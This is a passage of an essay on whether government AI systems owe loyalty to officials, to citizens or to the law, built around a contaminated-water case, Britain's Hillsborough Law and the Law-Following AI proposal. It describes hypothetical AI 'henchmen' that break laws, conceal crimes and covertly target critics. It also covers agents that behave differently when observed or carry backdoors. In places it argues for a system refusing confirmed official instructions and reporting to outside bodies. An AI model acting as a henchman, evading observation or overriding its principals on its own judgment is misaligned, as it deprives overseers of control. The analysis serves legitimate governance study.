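Fox-Decent's answer, in a passage Endicott quotes, is that the most basic fiduciary duty is fidelity to the purposes for which someone holds power over others, and that loyalty to a particular person or class is less fundamental. Charitable trusts support this view, since the trustees of a cancer charity are fiduciaries even though nobody can wind it up and take the money. But this answer brings the theory very close to Endicott's own, and Endicott warns that the greatest risk to the fiduciary project is that it will become impossible to disagree with.

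The remaining difference is whether an individual can claim anything for herself. Endicott discusses a 1941 English case in which a public board carelessly tried to stop a flood on a farm. The land stayed under water for six months, when careful work would have drained it in days. The House of Lords held that the board owed the farmer a duty not to make things worse, but no duty to take care in helping him. Endicott defends the result, partly because an agency that had to pay for every careless failure to help might help fewer people. By the same reasoning, the water ministry might owe the whole town an effort to keep its water clean but owe no single resident a warning. But falsely telling a resident that the water is safe leaves her worse off than not answering, because she might otherwise have bought bottled water. So even on Endicott's narrower account, the ministry may not deceive her.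 He and the fiduciary theorists would disagree only about whether it owes her candor.

### Service rules in Germany and the United States

Some governments' service rules state that officials serve the public. Germany's Federal Civil Service Act requires civil servants to serve the whole people, not a party, and to carry out their duties impartially and for the public good. The Weimar constitution of 1919 had a similar rule. Such rules are hard to reconcile with the Armstrong Memorandum, under which the civil service had no responsibility separate from the government of the day. But the same German act also requires civil servants to follow their superiors' instructions and keep official matters confidential.

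The US Congress adopted a Code of Ethics for Government Service in 1958. It tells anyone in government service to put loyalty to country above loyalty to "persons, party, or Government department", to expose corruption wherever they discover it, and to remember that public office is a public trust. Congress adopted it by concurrent resolution, which does not have the force of law, so an official who followed it against a superior's wishes would need some other law for protection.

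Under both countries' rules, officials cannot justify obedience by arguing that they owe loyalty only to the person giving the order. But neither rule lets the public give instructions or requires officials to volunteer what they know about a danger to the public.

### The Hillsborough Law

Britain may soon have a stricter rule under the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law. The bill grew out of a campaign by the families of 97 Liverpool football fans who died after a crush at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield in 1989. In 2012 an independent inquiry found that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), the bill's main purpose is to make officials and public authorities perform their functions in the public interest, with candour, transparency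 and frankness.

The statutory duty of candour is narrower than that purpose. Officials and authorities owe it to inquiries, inquests and certain other investigations. They must come forward if they have relevant information, without waiting for a request. Once the person in charge directs them to assist, they must also point out what is especially significant, correct errors and omissions, and act without favoring their own position. Failing to comply is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, if the person intends to impede the investigation or, for some failures, is reckless.

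The duty also applies to contractors whose service to a public authority had a significant effect on the public. The ministry's example is a company whose faulty software causes harm like the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted its own branch managers over losses that its computer system had recorded in error. The duty could also cover an AI company that supplied a ministry, but only if the company contracted with it directly, so a developer that sold its model through an intermediary might not be covered.

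The bill forbids deceiving the public and leaves most candor toward it to codes of ethics that each authority must write. An official or authority would commit an offence by acting either intending to mislead the public or reckless about misleading it, if they knew or ought to have known that the act was seriously improper. A press officer who had an AI system write the denial in the water case could not blame the software, because the offence depends on what the official intended and knew.

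In the speech *My QSD on Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, Jones (2026), a member of the House of Lords, told the House that this offence was less understood than the duty of candour but "vastly more consequential". She called the debate to ask why members of both Houses are exempt from the offence. ExecProsec's *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, from a campaign group, complains that ministers, police, nurses and civil servants are covered while ordinary MPs and peers are not. The campaign would still exempt what lawmakers say in parliamentary proceedings, which the Bill of Rights of 1689 protects from the courts. It would therefore still be up to Parliament to act if a minister gave the Commons a false date, as happened over the Belgrano.

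The longest dispute was over whether the bill would cover the intelligence services. Lawless (2026) reports in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that this delayed the bill's passage. After pressure from the bereaved families, the government agreed to include the services, with a secure process for information that could affect national security. An intelligence officer with relevant information must give it to the head of the service, who must pass it to the inquiry. The head may hold it back while applying for legal restrictions on its disclosure, but must show the inquiry as much as it needs to decide the application. The other exception applies when someone asks a minister to replace the inquiry with a statutory one, which has stronger powers. Vaz, an MP, notes in a summary, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*,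 that the bill does not override the Official Secrets Act 1989.

This is a real concession to the families, since the heads of the services must now come forward like everyone else. But individual officers still report what they know to a superior, who may have the most to lose. An AI system that searched a service's files for relevant papers would help an honest head come forward, but it would also show a dishonest one which papers were damaging.

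The bill is not yet law. The Commons approved it unanimously on July 14, 2026, and Lawless expected the Lords to approve it within weeks. UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page, last updated on November 26, still showed it in the Lords, with its current text dated October 21. ExecProsec expects a vote on the exemption for lawmakers on December 7.

In the Commons debate Andy Burnham, who was about to become prime minister, welcomed "a passing of power from the authorities to the hands of ordinary people". But most of the new power would go to judges, coroners and the chairs of inquiries, who can demand answers on the public's behalf. The duty of candour would not help the resident in the water case until somebody opened an investigation, and by then she might have been drinking the water for years.

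### A principal that gives no instructions

Suppose the ministry wanted its system to take instructions from citizens. It could not obey all of them, since one resident might want new pipes and her neighbor might want lower bills. Voting would not always settle the matter. The town could split into three equal groups over how to clean up its water supply. The first group prefers a new treatment plant, then water piped from the next town, then filters in every home. The second prefers piped water, then filters, then the plant. The third prefers filters, then the plant, then piped water. Two thirds of the town prefer the plant to piped water, two thirds prefer piped water to filters, and two thirds prefer filters to the plant, so every option loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785. It shows that even when each citizen has clear preferences, there can be no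 collective preference for a system to follow.

Elections deal with this by giving somebody the power to decide, so the system would again answer to a minister. A system that instead acted on its prediction of what citizens would want after reflection would be substituting its judgment for theirs, which OpenAI's Model Spec warns against, and it would be doing so with a ministry's powers.

The same difficulty arises in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), which applies principal-agent theory to government AI. The standard theory assumes a unified principal who sets the terms on which the agent works. The paper calls the public the "ultimate principal", but in its account policymakers and senior administrators set the terms.

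A defender of the citizens' view can accept that citizens give the system no instructions, since the child in the trustee's care gives none either. Citizens can still be the people the system works for and the people who judge the officials in charge of it. But the defender has to give up the idea that a system serves citizens by obeying them, and explain what else they can claim from it.

As beneficiaries, people can claim the facts they need to protect themselves, much as trust beneficiaries can under the Uniform Trust Code. As judges of their government, they can claim the facts that show how officials have used their power, and they have an even stronger claim not to be deceived about those facts. Davis's objection is much weaker against these claims than against a theory of what policy would be best. Residents who want new pipes and those who want lower bills need the same laboratory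 result to argue about what to do. Even a hotel owner who hopes the news stays quiet until the end of the summer would want to know the result before drinking the water.

These claims have limits. A resident cannot order the ministry's system to show her a neighbor's complaint, because the ministry holds that complaint for the neighbor too. Some secrets protect the people they are kept from, and citizens might accept rules that allow such secrets. In practice, the citizens' view differs from the officials' view because it requires the ministry to have a reason to withhold information, other than saving the minister from embarrassment, whereas Armstrong's doctrine required a civil servant to have authority to disclose it.

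If a ministry wrongly withholds information, its software should report this to auditors, inspectors or legislative committees rather than publish the information itself. The duty of candor belongs to the ministry, and the software is one way the ministry carries it out. Similarly, a clerk at a trust company who finds that a trustee has been stealing should tell someone with the power to stop it, but finding the theft does not make him the new trustee. Auditors, inspectors and legislative committees already judge officials on behalf of citizens, who cannot all do it themselves.

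### Trust and the sense of control

Wuttke and colleagues also tested how people in the United Kingdom feel about delegating government work to AI. They fixed their hypotheses and methods in advance, recruited 1,201 people through an online panel, and analyzed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short scenarios, on tax administration, welfare claims and the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. Some scenarios described human officials doing the work, and others described an AI system doing it with practical benefits. The rest described the AI system and its benefits but added a warning that the government might come to depend on the AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that outsiders could not see how it reached them.

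When the scenario mentioned only the AI system's benefits, average trust in government was 3.71, compared with 3.21 with human officials. But the sense of having lost control was also higher, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The two measures match two senses of "principal" quite well, the party whose interests are served and the party in charge. The trust score drew on whether the government acts in its citizens' best interests and makes quick and good decisions. The control score drew on whether "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and whether anonymous forces decide matters that affect the respondent's life.

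The warnings had much larger effects. The sense of lost control averaged 4.14 with human officials, 5.36 when people read that they might be unable to challenge the AI, and 5.43 with either of the other warnings. With human officials, 45.4 percent of people scored above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 81.6 percent with the warning about dependence. Every warning lowered trust below the level for human officials, and between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

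The larger effects call for some caution because the scenarios with human officials carried no matching warning. A paragraph about a tax inspector whose decisions nobody could appeal might have made people feel powerless too. Respondents were also reacting to a description they had just read, not to a letter from the tax office. The small effect of the favorable scenario is more informative because that scenario mentioned no danger. It suggests that citizens' satisfaction with a service doesn't show that a ministry's system treats them as principals. However, a survey of feelings can't show whether citizens had much control to begin with.

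### The water case

On the citizens' view, the system should tell the resident that a laboratory has found contamination in the town's water supply, that the ministry has not yet published or confirmed the result, and that she should drink something else until it does. The minister's power to withhold the finding was never meant to protect him, and she needs the fact to look after herself. Laboratories make mistakes, though, and a false alarm could frighten a town and close its cafés for a week, so the system must also report how uncertain the result is.

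Answering her is also not enough, because a trustee must be fair to all the beneficiaries, and neighbors who never thought to ask are drinking the same water. As soon as the system reads the finding, it should press officials to warn the whole town. Endicott could agree with this even if he doubted that any one resident had a right to the answer, since he counts bridges and public health systems among the public goods that officials may pursue.

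In practice, a ministry's instructions to the AI system on its help page may prevent it from answering a citizen candidly, because the system gives those instructions priority over her question. Anyone who wants the system to be candid with her must put that requirement in the instructions, or in law, before she asks.

As on the officials' view, the system should put the finding near the top of the minister's briefing, but it should add that the residents do not know yet and need to. It can write the press officer a statement that leaves out the details of the finding if the statement tells people not to drink the water while tests continue. Without that warning, the omission would mislead people, and the system should decline to write the statement even if senior officials confirm the instruction. It should also refuse to write the denial. If the ministry then does nothing, the system should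 be able to alert the water regulator or an auditor, whereas the officials' view would keep the matter inside the department. Supporters of the citizens' view disagree about what should happen if the regulator also does nothing. Private trust law is little help to them, because the beneficiary of a private trust can always go to court.

The residents who complained about the water are among the people the ministry serves. If an official wants their names to send them bottled water, sharing the names benefits them, and the system should do it. If the minister wants to know which of his critics are behind the complaints, he would be using power he holds on the residents' behalf against them, and the system should refuse even if no law forbids the request. But the minister would probably say he needed the names to trace the contamination. The system would have to decide whether to believe him,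 and it could not do that just by being loyal to the public.

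## The view that the law limits loyalty to officials

On a third view, officials instruct a government AI system, but the system refuses to break the law for them. This view is appealing because a privacy statute could settle the minister's request for the complainants' names without requiring the system to guess his intentions or what the public wants. Its fullest statement is *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues. Officials are still principals in the sense that they give the instructions. Citizens limit what officials can ask for, but only through the laws their representatives have passed.

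### Loyalty within the law

The article is about AI agents that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as well as a human expert would. It calls an agent loyal if the agent consistently follows its principal's instructions and acts for the principal's benefit. A law-following agent is also loyal, but it refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. For example, if a minister asks who leaked a document, the agent may search the ministry's logs but may not break into a journalist's email.

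O'Keefe and colleagues ask agents to obey only some laws. Their list includes central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, and they are unsure what else belongs on it. They would also let an agent run some legal risk, since it is often hard to predict how a law will apply. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code, whereas a law-following agent would read statutes and judgments in ordinary language and keep up with changes to them.

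The article argues for holding AI to the law rather than to ethical rules chosen by an AI company, because the law has more legitimacy. Elected legislatures make statutes, people largely agree on where to find the law, and courts settle disputes about what it means, though not disputes about ethics. In 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse people when users asked for German soldiers of 1943, and many critics concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products.

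This argument is stronger in some countries than in others. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a US bill must pass bodies chosen by different electorates, so new laws need broad agreement. In Britain, a government with a firm majority in the Commons can usually change a law that restricts it.

### AI henchmen

The article contrasts law-following agents with AI henchmen, which are just as loyal but treat the law only as a set of consequences to weigh. A henchman breaks the law whenever that helps its principal and obeys it when breaking it would hurt its principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes likewise described a "bad man" who wants to know the law only to predict what will happen to him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, by contrast, described people who accept a rule and use it to guide and judge conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues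 want agents to behave like Hart's people, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside the agents.

An AI henchman could be more dangerous than a human accomplice. It has no reason to betray its principal for a lighter sentence, and someone can erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from its principal so he could truthfully deny knowing about them.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes an invented case in which a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers. Human soldiers would have had a legal duty to refuse the order. In another invented case, AI agents at the tax agency pick the government's opponents for audits and leave no record of a deliberate choice. The second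 case is probably the better guide to what could go wrong, because a candidate's death would set off an enormous investigation, while each audit would look routine to the person who received it.

### Why liability comes too late

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan take no strong position on whether the law should ban private AI henchmen, but they are much firmer that it should ban them in government. Victims can sue private companies, and regulators can fine them. Legal immunities protect many officials from lawsuits, and governments often pay the damages when a suit succeeds. The threat of prison still deters human officials but not software.

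O'Keefe and colleagues work through a case in a US state prison. A prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The prisoner insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. By the time the prisoner's lawyer returns their call the next day, it is too late to prevent the damage. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating a clearly established constitutional right, and the state will probably pay.

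The article then replaces the warden with an AI agent that forges the same note. The statute allows suits only against a "person", and the agent is not one. The medical staff are not liable because the note deceived them, and the state itself is immune in this example, so the prisoner has nobody to sue.

The gap is real, but narrower than the example suggests, because no human ordered the forgery. If an official had told the agent to make an example of the prisoner, the prisoner could still try to sue that official. Congress could also close much of the gap, and the article suggests a new right to sue the federal government over harm done by its AI henchmen, though no payment would restore the prisoner's sight. Scholars discussed the proposal and its weaknesses at a workshop, where few participants disputed the premise that liability deters a government's AI agents less than its human ones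 (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

### Duties without rights

AI agents cannot currently break the law, because the law imposes duties only on persons. In a 2025 article, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan compare telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow or a rock to do so. They propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but need not have any rights. Young children are in roughly the reverse position, with rights but few duties. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they firmly reject as a model.

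O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, argues that a simpler method, asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, will stop working as agents become less like people. An agent might copy itself, deal with hundreds of people at once and erase its own memory, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The method also fails for any law that applies only to AI. Giving agents actual duties still leaves some difficulties. For example, many crimes require intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that this concept may not suit AI systems.

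At the workshop, some participants worried that the new legal status would distract attention from the companies that build the agents. Others thought a court could not fairly decide whether an agent had broken the law unless the agent had some rights, such as a right to a lawyer or an appeal. In their account of the workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues accept the second criticism but expect agents to need far fewer rights than people have.

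A ministry could avoid most of this argument by requiring in its contracts that a system refuse any act that would be illegal for the official requesting it. The official already has the legal duty, so nobody has to decide what the software is. This would be enough for the water case, because a press officer could carry out all five requests by hand, though more slowly.

### Proof as a condition of funding

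O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that Congress fund an agency's purchase and use of AI agents only on condition that the agents follow a specified set of laws. Congress would also specify a test, and the agency would have to show that an agent had passed it before putting the agent to work. The government already screens people in a similar way. For example, convicted felons generally cannot join the FBI.

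The 2025 article adds other ways to enforce the requirement. Courts could set aside regulatory orders that came from an AI henchman, and Congress could require the government to run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents.

A test is useful only if the agent behaves the same way afterwards. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could know that an agent obeys the law when nobody is watching, or that it has no backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off its limits. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that an agent may only appear to follow the law while under observation. Inspectors would therefore have to keep testing the system after the agency had added its own instructions and put it to work. This would take time, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that slowing the government's use of AI is perhaps the most significant objection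 to their proposal. They think good design can address this problem but have not yet produced such a design.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would insist on proof for agents that carry out surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing and imprisonment, but they suggest that an agent that designs information materials for national parks probably needs no such test. A water ministry's public notices are much more like park leaflets than prosecutions, yet a false notice could make a whole town ill. A funding condition that listed only coercive powers would not cover agents working in the ministry's press office.

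### Candor toward legislatures, courts and auditors

A law-following agent can refuse an order without telling anyone. If it refuses to forge a laboratory report, it has obeyed the law, but the official can still try to get the forgery another way. On a wider version of the view, a government system should serve the constitutional order as a whole, including the bodies that check the executive. Those bodies would then be entitled to candor from the system in their own right.

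Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by legal scholars, asks whether an AI system should report abuses to Congress by itself in appropriate cases, send live updates to chosen committees, or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders. It also asks about a more modest option, in which a second AI audits the first without revealing sensitive information. Finally, it asks whether inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits them for Congress, need new powers. The scholars worry that officials will give their most controversial work to AI because AI won't leak it.

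Sebastian Benthall, a participant in the 2025 workshop, took the idea further. He suggested that AI systems might have fiduciary duties to a broad set of parties, perhaps including "the general public" or even "the Constitution", and would balance those duties against each other. He is right that a government system has more than one master. But balancing these duties would leave the software a great deal of discretion, because "the Constitution" is a much less clear instruction than a subpoena. The mandate argument is strongest against that kind of discretion.

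Giving each body what the law already entitles it to is safer, but automatic compliance could still go too far. A government may contest a subpoena, for instance because the papers would expose an informant. If the system sent the papers at once, no judge could rule on the objection in time. The system could instead find and preserve every relevant paper and give the committee a list of what the ministry is holding back, described in general terms where necessary. When the Foreign Affairs Committee asked about the Belgrano, it received only a general narrative, and it could have seen from such a list what was missing. Once a court has ruled, the system should comply. An auditor with a legal right of access should be able to question the system directly, without the press office rewriting its answers.

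The legal limits on an AI system's loyalty to officials depend on someone receiving its reports and acting on them. Lawfare lists mass firings of inspectors general among the recent strains on American government, and says that Congress often goes along when presidents take over its responsibilities.

### Lawful orders that do harm

Most government secrecy, most government advertising campaigns and much government surveillance are legal. A minister who holds back an embarrassing test result until after a local election may break no law. If legality were the only limit, as in the Pentagon's demand that AI companies permit all lawful uses of their models, an AI system would have to help with all of this.

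O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that many immoral actions are legal, "often rightfully so", and they do not want the law to be the only constraint on an agent besides its principal's wishes. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that some ethical constraints are probably desirable. This is sensible, but somebody has to choose those constraints, which brings back the problem that the appeal to law was meant to solve. If the developer chooses them, a private company is again setting limits on an elected government.

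A legislature could set these limits instead, such as by passing a law against deceiving the public. This would fit the argument from legitimacy well, but it would be slow because the officials the law would restrain often control what the legislature debates. Britain's proposed Hillsborough Law has still not passed, 37 years after the disaster.

An agent could also follow the law too strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues report from the workshop that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators often write rules more broadly than they expect anyone to apply them. A system that read a privacy law as strictly as possible might refuse to share the complainants' addresses with the driver delivering their bottled water.

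### Who decides what the law means

AI models have become good at legal reasoning. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, a B was the highest grade GPT-3.5 could manage when it took law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in the spring of 2025. But even excellent lawyers disagree about what the law requires, so an AI agent also needs a rule for what to do when the law is unclear.

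An AI agent could use its own judgment about what the law requires, but O'Keefe and colleagues fear that it might then reach a wildly unorthodox conclusion and act on it. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule, as US federal judges do when they apply state law that the state's highest court has not made clear. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, so the agent could not call an act legal because it expected to hide the evidence or obtain a presidential pardon. This method also would not help with the many rules on the executive branch that are unlikely ever to reach a court.

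In the United States, the executive mostly interprets those rules for itself. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, but usually delegates this to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office does not publish all of its opinions. In August 2002 it secretly advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. The opinion leaked in June 2004, and the department soon withdrew it. An agent that treated the office's opinions as the law would have relied on this one for almost two years. Lawfare says that presidents increasingly use such opinions to shield legally dubious acts, and asks whether the office needs reform.

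An AI agent that could reject the office's opinions, though, would be able to overrule the president's reading of the law. The Supreme Court has been receptive to broad claims of presidential power, and might hold that Congress cannot require this. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress can, but they do not state them, and they say they want the case to be "airtight".

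Supporters of this view can point out that soldiers already have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and that civil servants have some right to refuse as well, though its extent is unclear. They can also point out that Congress doesn't have to pay for AI agents at all, and that a president whose agent refuses an order can still ask a human. But Lawfare treats the limits of Congress's power to attach conditions to AI purchases as unsettled, so these points don't yet answer the objection.

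Giving courts the final word could also make a single district judge extraordinarily powerful, if that judge's ruling could immediately change the behavior of every government agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges picked at random from around the country. This would make an eccentric ruling less likely, but judges still could not review secret opinions, because nobody outside the executive would know about them.

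### The water case

The table compares the three views. Its last column shows the narrow version of law-following AI, without the wider duties to legislatures, courts and auditors.

| Request | Officials as principals | Citizens as principals | Loyalty within the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief the minister | Put the finding near the top | Do the same, and press for a public warning | Include the finding, unless the minister has asked not to know |
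| Write a statement that omits the finding | Object, then write it if senior officials confirm | Refuse, unless it tells people not to drink the water | Write it, unless the law requires a warning |
| Write a denial | Refuse, under the 1987 rules | Refuse | Refuse only if a law forbids it |
| Answer the resident | Say that it cannot answer | Tell her about the finding | Say that it cannot answer, unless the law requires a warning |
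| List the complainants | Hand over the list, unless a law forbids it | Share the names to help them, but not to punish them | Refuse if the purpose is illegal |

Little law governs the minister's briefing, so the result depends on how loyalty is defined. Armstrong required civil servants to give ministers all the relevant information they had, but the article defines loyalty by the principal's benefit and instructions. If a minister has told the system not to pass on bad test results, a law-following system might withhold them from him.

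What the system should do about the misleading statement and the resident's question may depend on the contaminant. US law requires water suppliers to warn customers within 24 hours if they find the bacterium E. coli in the supply, but often allows 30 days when a chemical exceeds its limit. The duty generally falls on the supplier, so a ministry that merely holds a laboratory report may have no duty to warn. If the ministry does have a duty, the system should refuse to help it miss the deadline and should give the resident the warning. If it doesn't, she may have to make a public records request, which can take weeks.

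Whether the system writes the denial depends on the country. If Britain passes the Hillsborough Law, which would make misleading the public an offence, a law-following system there would have to refuse. The United States has no general law against an agency lying to the public, so an American system that followed only the law might write a denial that a British civil servant could have resisted in 1987 under Armstrong's revised rules. On the wider version of the view, the American system would at least have to tell an auditor what the ministry knew at the time and who had asked for the denial.

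The law is most useful when the minister asks for the list of complainants. The US Constitution forbids officials from punishing people for criticizing the government, and European data protection law restricts the use of personal data for new purposes. The system can therefore refuse to help the minister find his critics without needing a theory of his mandate. If he says he wants to trace the contamination, the system cannot tell whether he is lying, but it can give him a map of the complaints by street and date, without the names. European law already requires public bodies to use no more personal data than they need.

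## Can citizens consent to secrets they cannot know?

The laboratory finding in the water case was unpublished but not classified. Laws or orders restrict classified information to people with a security clearance, usually because an enemy could use it, and public records laws exempt it from disclosure. If citizens have agreed to those rules, a government AI system that keeps a military secret from them is doing what they want. But it is hard to see how people can agree to have a secret kept from them without first learning what it is.

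### Policies that fail once people know about them

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the usual statement of this problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Some policies that citizens want would fail if officials made them public. For example, police cannot publish the license plates of their unmarked cars, and an army cannot announce a raid. But citizens in a democracy are supposed to judge what officials do in their name, and they can judge only what they know about. Thompson saw this as a conflict within democracy, because the same voters may want both the policy and the right to judge it.

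Politicians can change their view of the conflict once they hold office. *Opening Doors* (Ellington, 2004), a paper on freedom of information laws, quotes Margaret Thatcher telling the Commons in 1960, as a new MP, that publicity is "the greatest and most effective check against arbitrary action". Twenty-four years later, as prime minister, she told Dalyell that he already had all the facts about the Belgrano.

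Thompson discusses several ways to ease the conflict. Officials can keep a policy secret only for as long as it needs secrecy, then publish it so that citizens can judge it. This works for an overnight raid but much less well for a thirty-year program, because the officials who started the program will have retired before anyone can vote against them. Officials can also disclose part of a policy. For example, a police force can say that it uses unmarked cars and how many drivers it has caught with them, without identifying the cars.

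Another remedy is second-order publicity, which means open public debate about the rules for keeping secrets, even while the secrets themselves stay hidden. The US government allowed some of this in 2017, when it published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies that find a software flaw decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying. Anyone can read and debate the criteria, but the charter doesn't show how officials apply them. The first figures the government published, for the 2023 fiscal year, included the number of flaws disclosed (39) but not the number kept.

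Thompson asks for an actual debate. Immanuel Kant asked for less in 1795, when he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this test is hypothetical and covers only the principle, so it may leave room for actual secrecy. An official or an AI system could apply Kant's test in private and conclude that the secret passed. The legal philosopher David Luban thought officials would be more likely to write policies that could survive publicity if they expected to face it.

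### Two models of self-rule

The conflict is sharpest on a view of democracy associated with Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which officials are extensions of the citizens' own will and should act as openly as they can. Under a second model, called entrusted authority, citizens rule themselves by choosing people to act for them. Someone who lets a trusted friend manage her savings still runs her own life, as long as she can take the money back. A country can likewise leave some decisions to people better placed to make them. It can also mix the models, using entrusted authority for defense and Rousseau's for schools.

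Most of what citizens authorize under the second model is tacit. A customer who asks a mechanic to fix her engine also allows him to open the hood and start the car, though she never says so. By the same reasoning, voters who want protection from attack have authorized whatever secrecy that protection requires. The philosopher Glen Newey argued in 1997 that they may even have authorized lies, if officials have no other way to reach the goal.

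Defenders of this model can attach conditions. The goal must be important, concealment must be vital to it, the act must be permissible in itself, and citizens must not have clearly opposed acts of that kind. Officials also may not hide a practice because it would shock the public, since people who act for citizens should follow the norms those citizens profess. That would rule out keeping the Justice Department's 2002 advice on torture secret.

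The condition about opposition is the weak one, because citizens cannot oppose a kind of act they have never heard of. The better officials hide something, the more easily they meet the condition. The comparison with savings has the same gap, because the owner will think to withdraw her money only if she sees the statements. Entrusted authority is a good defense of secret details within a publicly known policy, such as the date of a raid in a declared war, but a poor defense of a policy whose existence is secret.

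### A right to classify

The political philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska defends secrecy on different grounds. In *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, she starts from what political authority is, whereas earlier writers had mostly asked what limits a democratic government should respect when it acts in secret. Authority is content-independent, meaning a decision binds people because of who made it and how, whatever they think of its merits. A driver must obey a speed limit that she considers too low. If a government's authority never depended on citizens approving the content of each decision, hiding the content does not by itself destroy the authority, and a democratic government's right to decide would include a right to classify.

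In separate work, Mokrosinska criticizes the more familiar appeal to necessity, which treats secrecy as a breach of democratic principle that officials must sometimes commit to keep people safe. Showing that a secret was useful does not show that officials had a right to keep it. An AI system configured to follow a rule of necessity would have to estimate the danger of each disclosure, and officials could always describe some danger. Under a rule of authority, the system would only have to check that an official with the power to classify a document had done so under valid rules, which software can do far more reliably than it can estimate danger.

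But the driver who obeys the speed limit can read it, complain about it and vote for a candidate who promises to raise it. Content-independence explains why she must obey in the meantime, but it does not give the government a right to hide its decisions from her forever. So Mokrosinska's argument supports letting officials make the first decision about secrecy, but someone else must still be able to review that decision.

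### Who checks the people who keep secrets

In his 2013 book *Secrets and Leaks*, Rahul Sagar, another political theorist, doubts that anyone can do this in a way that citizens could trust. He argues that judges seldom know enough about military or intelligence matters to reject an official's prediction of harm, so they tend to defer. Legislators on oversight committees depend on the agencies for information and work behind closed doors, so voters cannot tell whether they have been vigilant, lazy or partisan. A new watchdog with full access would attract the same suspicion. The remaining candidates are insiders who disclose secrets without permission, but they are also unelected.

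Sagar's doubts count heavily against second-order publicity, because voters can get the rule they want and still not know whether officials obey it. They count less against using several checks at once, because a judge appointed for life, an opposition legislator and a career inspector would each need a different reason to keep quiet about the same abuse.

The law professor David Pozen offers a way to tell which secrets most need checking. His 2010 article *Deep Secrecy* measures a secret's depth by how many people know it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they learn it. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that officials are keeping something from them. The contents of the president's daily intelligence briefing are a shallow secret, for example, because everyone knows the briefing takes place. A secret is deep if a small group of like-minded officials hides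 its existence. Citizens can't ask about a deep secret, let alone protest, sue or vote over it as they can with a shallow one.

AI can deepen a secret without anyone intending it. A program that once needed two hundred cleared analysts might need only a dozen people and a language model, and the dozen might all work in the same office. Far fewer people, and fewer kinds of people, would then know that the program existed, even though the contents of its files would be no more secret than before.

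### The seeds that nobody explained

Shallow secrets can also do harm, even when they are innocent. In 2000 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian technical standards, published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. These signatures let computers prove who sent a message and let websites prove their identity. Each of the best-known curves is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, calculated with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Everyone who uses a given curve relies on the same a and b, so a hidden weakness in those numbers would affect every user.

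The designers derived b from a starting number, called a seed, to show that nobody had chosen b for a bad purpose. They put the seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, and calculated b from the output. Anyone could verify this calculation, but not where the seed came from. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had supplied the seeds without explanation. An agency that knew of a secret weakness in a small share of curves could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

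People had grounds for suspicion because the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. The usual story about the seeds was harmless. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who produced them in 1997, recalled hashing a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise, but this was hard to prove because nobody could find the sentence.

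In October 2026 one of Anthropic's internal Claude models worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda rewrote the procedure himself and checked the result, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). He had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, partly because speculation about the seeds was harming confidence in sound cryptography.

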